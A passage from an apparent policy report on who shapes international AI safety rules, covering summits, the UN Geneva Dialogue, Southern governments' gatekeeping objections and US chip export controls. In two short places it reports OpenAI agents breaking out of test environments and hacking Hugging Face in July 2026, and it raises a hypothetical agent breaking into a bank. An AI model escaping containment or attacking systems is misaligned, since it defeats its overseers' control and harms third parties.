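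Limits on frontier AI would fall hardest on the states that have it. Chesterman observes that in talks on autonomous weapons, the governments better able to deploy such weapons were generally less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The Partnership asked its weaker side to make the painful changes, but with frontier AI the reluctant party may be Washington or Beijing. No Southern government can offer a reward big enough to persuade either of them, so the prediction about conditionality has little bearing on the rules that may matter most.

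The risks of AI also run in both directions, whereas European governments in 1995 worried mainly about what might come north, such as migrants and bombs. A badly behaved AI model built in California could do harm in Accra, and *The LLM Mirage* points to surveillance tools that foreign suppliers export to Africa, south-east Asia and Latin America. Southern governments therefore have their own reasons to want rules, which makes a general stall less likely. But they may want rules on those exports before rules on frontier models, and the Charter talks got stuck partly over which dangers counted. A good test of the prediction about unequal power is whether harms in the South get into the binding parts of an agreement. The prediction about security is weaker for most countries, because few of them provide anything as urgently needed as the Tunisian coastguard.

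The Global South varies even more than the twelve Southern partners did. Saudi Arabia's state AI company belongs to a fund worth about a trillion dollars, and Abu Dhabi is building a large computing cluster with OpenAI. Egypt relies more on training and partnerships abroad, according to Pericàs Riera. The prediction about unequal power should hold best for the poorest states and worst for India and the Gulf. Suppliers are most likely to excuse the Gulf states, which have money, energy and strategic value. An average would hide both patterns, and a forum with an Indian or Emirati chair might still exclude poorer states such as Malawi.

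Finally, AI changes far faster than anything the Partnership dealt with. Diplomats spent years on the Charter, and several generations of AI models can now appear in that time. Speed favours whoever already has a draft and enough experts, so it strengthens the prediction about unequal power. It weakens the prediction about testing, because MED POL needed years to train its chemists, and the mercury they measured did not change while they learned. Conditionality may work better for AI. The EU could not easily take membership back from Hungary, but chips go out of date within a few years, so a government that wants the next generation has a reason to keep complying.

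## Who takes part in writing AI safety rules, and with what influence

A government can attend every international meeting on AI safety without affecting the rules. Diplomats use "inclusion" to mean at least five different things, and the record of the Euro-Mediterranean Partnership suggests distinguishing between them.

A state is *invited* when it can attend the negotiations. It *speaks* when it can state its position before the others have decided. It *drafts* when it can add wording that stays in the final text. It *sets the agenda* when it can force a discussion that others would rather avoid, or prevent one. It can *refuse* when saying no either changes the deal or leaves the state no worse off than before.

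A state can have some kinds of influence without others. In the Euro-Mediterranean Partnership, the Southern partners attended the meetings and could veto any joint security text, but the EU wrote most of the drafts and kept its main barriers to farm imports. Any government can decline to sign a voluntary declaration, so refusing gives it influence only if others need its signature.

### The main forums

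Two earlier measures of participation are already partly out of date. In 2024, the UN counted more than a hundred states outside all seven leading AI initiatives, and in a 2025 index, only six of 40 countries had signed all five of the key texts it tracked. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at the UN's Geneva talks that July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). About two thirds of the delegations were therefore newcomers.

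Attendance is the easiest of the five levels to count, and the forums differ much more on the others.

| Forum | Who attends and speaks | Who drafts | Who sets the agenda | What a Southern refusal achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Governments the host invites | Mostly the host | The host, which was India in 2026 | Little, since the texts are voluntary |
| Network of AI safety institutes | About ten members, with Kenya the only African founder | The members' scientists | The members | Nothing, for a state outside it |
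| OECD principles and G7 code of conduct | Members, and sometimes guests | Members | Members | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 46 European states, the EU and 11 others, five of them Latin American | All of these | Mainly the Europeans | The state stays outside, without a penalty |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 founding signatories | Unclear, though China proposed it | China, so far | Little |
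| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | The experts | The experts, within a UN mandate | Not applicable, since governments do not sign the reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | The co-chairs, who write a summary | The co-chairs, within a UN resolution | Unknown, since nobody has negotiated a text |

The AI safety summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. All 28 governments present and the EU signed the declaration on frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly, and the UK government named Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among them. At Seoul the following May, 27 governments and the EU agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example by helping terrorists to make biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists three African signatories, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

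Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported that only ten countries and the EU signed the summit text that led to the network of AI safety institutes. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models, and the network was set up to share what they learn about models, risks and accidents. Kenya joined when the members first met that November. The network was small mainly because it linked institutes that governments had already paid for, and few poorer countries had one. Even so, the statement with the most signatures from the Global South had the least practical content, and only a small group joined the network.

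About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). A poorer state's refusal would have drawn far less attention.

The governments hosting the AI summits have had real power over the agenda. Britain called its event the AI Safety Summit, France chose "AI Action" and India "AI Impact". India's summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South, and it gave more attention to development and access than to catastrophic risk. India's agenda changed what the summits discussed more than it changed the safety rules. The next summit will be in Geneva in June 2027.

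The G7 and the OECD involve non-members after the members have settled the text. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It also brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch with the leaders. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its binding AI convention for signature in 2024. Some Southern states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) helped to negotiate it, but no African state took part.

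China's organisation is an alternative to these bodies. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, a year before the signing in Shanghai. Experts at a meeting described by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought the signing was more about optics than commitments. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) classes the organisation as a cooperation body that makes no rules. So a state that joins gets a partner, and perhaps some training and software, but no part in writing rules on frontier AI, at least for now.

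### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was the first forum on the subject open to every state under a General Assembly mandate. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

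Poorer states had some say before the meeting too. The co-chairs spent six months consulting and received over 1,500 written submissions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that they also asked governments and other groups to volunteer to lead the four thematic discussions. Most Southern partners had less say than this in 1995. But Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants at a side meeting wanted clearer selection criteria and a safety system that did not concentrate expertise and money in the West.

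In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, data and computing power that a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups, including companies and campaigners, put safety first. Governments are therefore likely to resist a safety agreement that offers nothing on capacity, whatever scientists think of it.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

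- AI has great promise for development, but governments must weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so those gaps need sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
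- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

Hardly any government would object to these points, and none of them obliges anyone to do anything. They also obscure a disagreement about human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. According to Schoemaker, Uruguay's representative delivered that statement, so Uruguay had to leave out language it wanted when speaking for the bloc. Common positions give weak states more influence, but they omit whatever the members disagree about.

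The Barcelona Declaration covered over a similar disagreement about democracy. The legal scholars expect more from a different subject, access to AI and the ability to set conditions on it. This subject kept recurring in the statements and fits the UN's work on development, and they think it could lead to real commitments. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) connects access with safety. The Centre, a Geneva research body run by developing countries, asked for those countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, and for results that auditors could check.

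Guterres had named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD. The Dialogue adopted no red lines. Delegates said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace. The United States sent a White House adviser who mainly promoted AI adoption and economic growth. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings. The central difficulty, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), is that the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes agreement harder.

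### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the day before the leaders' speeches began at the UN, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short appeal. It followed an incident in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

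The signatories made three demands, which appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious accidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
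3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The Call's wording leaves the hardest points open. The first demand is for "mandatory" testing, but it is addressed to companies, which cannot bind their competitors. The third is only that states explore an institution. Still, the Call is more specific than anything from Geneva, and it deals directly with frontier AI.

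Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries, plus the European Commission's president among them, put their names to it at the launch.

| Region | Countries at launch | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | 11 |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
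| Rest of Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |
| Oceania | Australia | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | 0 |
| South Asia | None | 0 |

Over half the countries were European. The United States, China and India did not sign. By 20 November the number of signatories had grown to 32 states, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It is unclear whether Kenya or South Africa changed any of the wording before the launch. Leaders who joined afterwards were endorsing a finished text, so of the five levels, theirs was the one where a state can sign or refuse.

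The leaders wrote that tighter oversight must not leave some countries further behind in benefiting from AI, and they included access to evaluation in their second demand. They named no sum, date or organisation for delivering on this promise. The ministers of 1995 were similarly vague about farm trade. Access to evaluation is also much narrower than access to models or chips. It would let a health ministry in Nairobi find out whether a diagnostic system is safe, but would not help it buy one.

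### "A new form of gatekeeping"

Several governments outside the Western AI powers gave their views on such efforts in New York the same week. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took seriously the calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development. But he said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning a way for a few countries or companies to control who gets the technology. Nigeria went further. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, reading the president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them.

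Barbados and South Africa objected more to who writes the rules than to the rules themselves. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules", and linked this to the minerals the continent supplies. South Africa had signed the Call three days earlier, so a government can support a text and still object to how it was written.

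Southern countries do not share a single position here. Nigeria's case also shows that a government's signature on a statement is weak evidence of its priorities. Nigeria had endorsed the statements on severe risk at both Bletchley and Seoul, but its speech suggests that its leaders did not adopt those summits' priorities as their own. The speech did not strictly contradict the statements, because a government can accept that a danger exists and still refuse to let it dominate policy.

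Whether the gatekeeping objection is right depends on what the rule restricts. If the leading companies all trained their next models more slowly and changed nothing else, others would probably have time to narrow the gap, which would slightly favour Pakistan. But a slowdown tends to come with other rules, such as limits on who may download a model or tests that only a rich company can afford to pass. Those rules would protect the leaders' position, even if the people who wrote them wanted only safety.

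Recent evidence also supports the objection. The US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, and states that had joined an American-led group on chip supply chains then asked for reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Washington acted alone, without an international rule. Countries that fear gatekeeping may therefore be better off with an agreement that specifies when a supplier can cut them off than with no agreement.

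### The Bridgetown summit

Mottley and Guterres took up these complaints at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people attended, according to the Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers left military uses off the programme and planned no negotiated text. The UN expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to be represented by experts.

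UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. He wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

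The deadline has little institutional support. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit it, and the only universal session scheduled before then is the two-day Dialogue in May. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, had said beforehand of the proposed framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. A text like that could be ready in a year and might well be useful, but it would be a declared norm on the Mediterranean scale.

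The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power and urged support for keeping frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said afterwards that the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

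Gill gave the best argument for the capacity part. High-income countries have about 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. An attack by a misbehaving AI agent can reach any country with an internet connection, so a rule requiring governments to report incidents would achieve little in countries with nobody to notice them.

Mottley made a more demanding proposal on stage. An interviewer asked whether a frontier AI company should have to pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether the government needed a "kill switch" to shut out the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and added that the power to stop had to be "a condition of the sale". Pakistan fears losing access to a supplier's models, whereas Mottley wants buyers to be able to shut a supplier out. Guterres's list for the framework did not include her proposal.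 A liability rule would cost AI companies money, so whether it gets into the framework is a better test of Southern influence than another paragraph on training.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most for frontier AI, have mostly dealt with each other bilaterally. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a policy institute at New York University. The same month, the two governments reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

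Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). No other government took part in writing whatever they agreed. Kenya, for example, had a seat in Geneva, and its president put his name to the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, but it had no role in the conversation most likely to affect what American and Chinese companies do.

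### A small club first, or all states?

The dispute over where to start is partly about fairness, but each side also has a practical case.

Supporters of a small club argue that an agreement between the United States, China and perhaps a dozen companies could cover nearly all frontier training. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Supporters add that a small group could agree quickly, which matters because AI changes fast. Countries that had not signed would benefit too, since preventing an AI agent from escaping a laboratory in California also makes Barbados safer. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard in July doubted that the General Assembly would produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues.

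States outside a club have changed its draft before. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then helped win additions, including the article that commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. But the nuclear powers never disarmed, despite the added article.

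Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University, makes the strongest argument for including every country from the start. Each club chooses its members, so states outside it have no standing there. States with something to trade can manage, but for the rest these bodies are "queues", where they wait for technology and standards on terms they cannot set. Whoever writes a standard first builds in their own assumptions, and latecomers pay to adapt. The Southern partners bore that expense when they adopted EU product rules, and a Tunisian packer still pays to meet them.

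A universal forum also lets weak states negotiate together. The EU dealt with its Mediterranean partners one by one, and they never built a common position. In the UN, the Group of 77 already has one, though it is limited on human rights. Some rules also work only if nearly every country adopts them, because a company can move a data centre to a country that has not signed them, and anyone can run an open-weight model almost anywhere.

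The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how a small group's rules can come to bind outsiders. French President Emmanuel Macron launched it on 9 November 2026 with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten AI companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing test results in a standard format. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, and that the French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Two weeks later, 18 heads of state and government had signed. In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets.

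If governments acted on that, the Call would stop being a voluntary promise among its signatories. A start-up in Lagos that wanted European customers would have to meet rules that six governments and ten companies had already agreed on. The essential-elements clause worked similarly, though the EU rarely enforced it.

Much of this dispute would go away if people said which rules they meant. A few states can reasonably begin limiting the training of frontier models without the others, because those limits bind their own companies. Once they make compliance a condition for buying, selling or receiving a model, they are governing people in other countries, who should help draft the rules. Incident-reporting rules apply to everyone from the start. But states used to writing their own rules may not notice, or may not mind, when those rules begin to govern others.

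### How the predictions are doing

The prediction that states without frontier AI would attend talks and sign texts without shaping them looks mostly right so far. Southern governments have plenty of seats, and as hosts and co-chairs they have gained power over the agenda, which they largely lacked in the early Partnership. Every UN text on AI governance now mentions capacity-building, but the leading AI states lose little by accepting such language until somebody asks them to pay for it. A Southern proposal that those states resisted and then accepted would refute the prediction, but nobody has yet pointed to one.

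This only weakly confirms the prediction, because testing it requires successive drafts of a negotiated agreement, and the universal forums have not negotiated one. The co-chairs wrote the Geneva summary themselves, and Bridgetown was never meant to produce a negotiated text. The prediction also missed that the strongest party might not want the rules. In the Mediterranean, the strongest party wanted the norms and the weaker ones resisted. With AI, two small northern countries wrote the most prominent safety appeal, and the American government, which is powerful enough to stay out easily, has been among the most reluctant to accept international rules.

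The prediction that rivalry between the United States and China would stall any forum that needed both countries is largely untested. The Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit went ahead, but neither required the two to agree on anything. The September deal on incidents came while their leaders were meeting, so it fits the expectation that work resumes when relations improve. The deal would count against the prediction only if both governments kept reporting incidents to each other through their next dispute. Rivalry also cannot be the only obstacle, since the United States objects to global governance as such, and Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

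It is too early to tell whether shared testing capacity will achieve more than declared values, as the pollution treaty suggests. Geneva partly fits that prediction, since delegates disagreed over human rights but came together over capacity. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, resembles MED POL in using common methods. But MED POL's most important feature was probably that UN agencies paid to train chemists in countries that had none, whereas the AI network began with governments that could fund their own institutes. More than twenty countries have put forward centres for a UN training network, and Guterres has proposed a $3 billion global fund for AI capacity, but the fund is still only a proposal.

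Testing AI in local languages would suit poorer countries especially well. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN panel published a brief on the value of countries doing this, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A tester who speaks the language can do much of the work with ordinary access to a model, without waiting for a company to open its internal systems. Kenya would be a good place to look for results because it belongs to the network and signed the Call, while neighbouring Uganda and Tanzania had neither joined nor signed at the start. If Kenyan regulators begin to act on their own testers' findings and regulators in the other two countries do not, that would be the first real evidence that Haas's account of the Mediterranean scientists also applies to AI.

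## Access to computing power and the conditions attached to it

Kenyan officials can test a model in Swahili through an ordinary account, but training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, which Kenya has to buy or rent from abroad. Access to these chips is the closest equivalent in AI to the market access that the EU offered its Southern partners, and one government, the United States, can grant or refuse most of the supply.

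### Why governments can control chips

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips that train frontier models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The United States also claims authority over chips that never enter its territory, including chips made in Taiwan, if American technology went into them. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) made this point to Brazilian readers.

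Buyers cannot easily hide a large purchase of AI chips. A frontier data centre needs tens of thousands of them, which are shipped with customs papers, and it can draw as much electricity as a city. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that the most expensive training runs will cost a billion dollars by 2027, which few organisations can afford.

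Control over chips is weakest for small shipments and rentals. A smuggler can move a few hundred chips, and an engineer in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Export law dealt mainly with shipments, so for years companies could rent computing power they could not legally import.

Countries other than the United States and China, including Japan and those in Europe, together have only about a tenth of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. Okolo and Raji report that almost half of all data centres are in the United States, but their count includes buildings that host ordinary websites. Oxford researchers found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI in 2025.

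A country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control it. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Many of these data centres serve foreign companies, so counting the chips in Malaysia would greatly overstate its power in AI.

### Three aims that get mixed up

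Governments control computing power to keep chips from rivals, to enforce safety rules, or to share the benefits of AI. Each aim calls for a different condition on access, though politicians often speak as if one policy could achieve all three.

To prevent diversion, in which chips reach someone the supplier did not approve, a supplier has to know who ends up using them. To enforce safety rules, it would ask what the user does with the chips, such as whether it tests a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. That condition would have to cover American companies as much as Malaysian ones, since OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026. Benefit-sharing would direct chips to those who lack them, such as a university in Accra that could not pay the market price.

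Exemptions are therefore a good clue to a policy's purpose. If a rule exempts some buyers because of their nationality, its purpose is probably not safety.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the most advanced chips to almost any country and divided the world into three groups. The top group was the United States and 18 allies (Mayer Brown, 2025), none of them in the Global South. The bottom group was countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and officials would normally have refused licences for exports to them.

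India, Brazil, Kenya and about 120 other countries were in the middle group. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* explains that officials would normally approve their licences up to a limit for each country. The basic limit was about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, when a single American company already had 100,000 in one place. Companies that met strict security standards and governments that signed an agreement with Washington could exceed the limit.

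According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rules were meant to give access to countries and companies that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". These measures mostly protected chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, so a company could have taken them all while building a dangerous model of its own.

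Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and several partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies then spent eighteen months unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

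### The Gulf deals and the American export programme

The same week, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and announced large chip deals with both. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in Abu Dhabi, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements.

Under American pressure, G42 had already removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The governments backed that investment with an assurance agreement that included a promise of responsible AI development, which is probably the closest any of these deals came to a safety condition. The Emirates also agreed to finance American data centres at least as powerful as their own, which would create jobs in Texas but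 did not address safety.

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a full package of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. The order's stated aims were to spread American technology and standards and to reduce other countries' reliance on America's adversaries. A government that buys the package also gets the American rules built into it, much as Tunisian packers got the EU's rules.

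### The rule of November 2026

The replacement came after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, filed the new rule on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before BIS collects comments, though some early reports called it a proposal.

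| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Conditional protection ends for shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence |

One of the rule's two main parts covers renting. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 such chips, a tiny fraction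 of a frontier cluster. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over linked sites.

The other part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, although their suppliers must report the sales. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

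This resembles the hub-and-spoke trade agreements, which gave investors a reason to build in France rather than Tunisia. Malaysians may still get computing power, but they are more likely to rent it from an American company than to own it. That suits Washington because it can supervise American companies more easily.

### How the five governments responded

Singapore's government said through a spokesperson that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and its officials began reviewing the rule with Washington. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was prepared and would examine data centres more closely because it did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China.

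On 27 November, Indonesia announced three measures to address US export controls on AI chips: a unified national position, stricter enforcement at home, and talks with Washington about how to get licences (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data centre operators to know who their customers were and what they were computing. Indonesia's police had already raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found empty server racks.

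Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply, but that Malaysia had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports. By 1 December he was asking Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, because his officials lacked the records to enforce the rule, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had required notice of re-exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but it lacked the means to put that norm into practice.

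The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept limits on Chinese or other foreign investors. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if the country wanted its chip industry to advance. But the November rule mainly concerns chips entering Malaysia, so either he was describing a separate demand from trade talks or he had misunderstood the rule. Five days later he called the situation quite worrying but under control, and two of his ministers were to assess its impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

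Brazil's government also began by assessing the impact. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that the rule gives no reason for Brazil's place on the list, and suggests the reason may be a data centre project linked to TikTok at the port of Pecém. Brazil was about to buy a public AI supercomputer for a billion reais and now needs American approval for the purchase, according to Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026). Machado da Costa's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported on 3 December that Serpro, the state's computing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it.

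Nvidia went further than the rule and by 26 November had told partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four south-east Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). On 27 November Hafid was still telling Indonesians that exports could continue under licence. A government can meet every condition and still not get its chips if the manufacturer decides the market is too risky.

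### Safety, or alignment with Washington?

| Measure | What the recipient has to accept | Does it concern AI safety? | Does it concern alignment with Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Limits by country group, plus security standards for going beyond them | Partly, since it guarded model weights against theft | Yes, since allies had the best terms |
| Gulf deals, 2025 | Security and reporting, distance from China, investment in America | Slightly | Yes |
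| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | An American package of chips and software | No | Yes, openly |
| Rule on sales to China, January 2026 | Checks on customers and remote use, and testing of the chips in America | Slightly | No |
| Interim final rule, November 2026 | Licences and checks on customers | Indirectly, by limiting what Chinese companies can train | Partly, since American buyers are exempt |

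None of these measures makes a buyer test a frontier model, report an accident or stop training when a model reaches a dangerous capability. American officials have been fairly open about this. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, as saying on 1 December that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology. He was talking about national security, not about whether partners are careful with dangerous models.

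The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) is an exception, because it replaced routine refusal of certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. The eligible chips include Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie. Indonesian buyers now face case-by-case review too. The United States still treats China more strictly overall, but a Brazilian official could reasonably ask why it eased terms for a rival in the same year that it tightened them for Brazil.

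### The case for the controls

Chips are very hard to recover once they leave a supplier's control. If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, Chinese companies obtained billions of dollars' worth of hardware that American law was supposed to deny them. A country that trains a stronger model can use it to find weaknesses in another country's power grid or to design weapons, so American officials have reason to worry about losing control of chips even if they are not protectionists. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips.

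The rule also closes a gap in existing law. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that since November 2023 they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Restricting these sales makes little sense if the subsidiary can rent the same chips from a nearby data centre. A licence requirement is also not a ban, and the governments of Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia all say they do not want to host companies that evade the controls.

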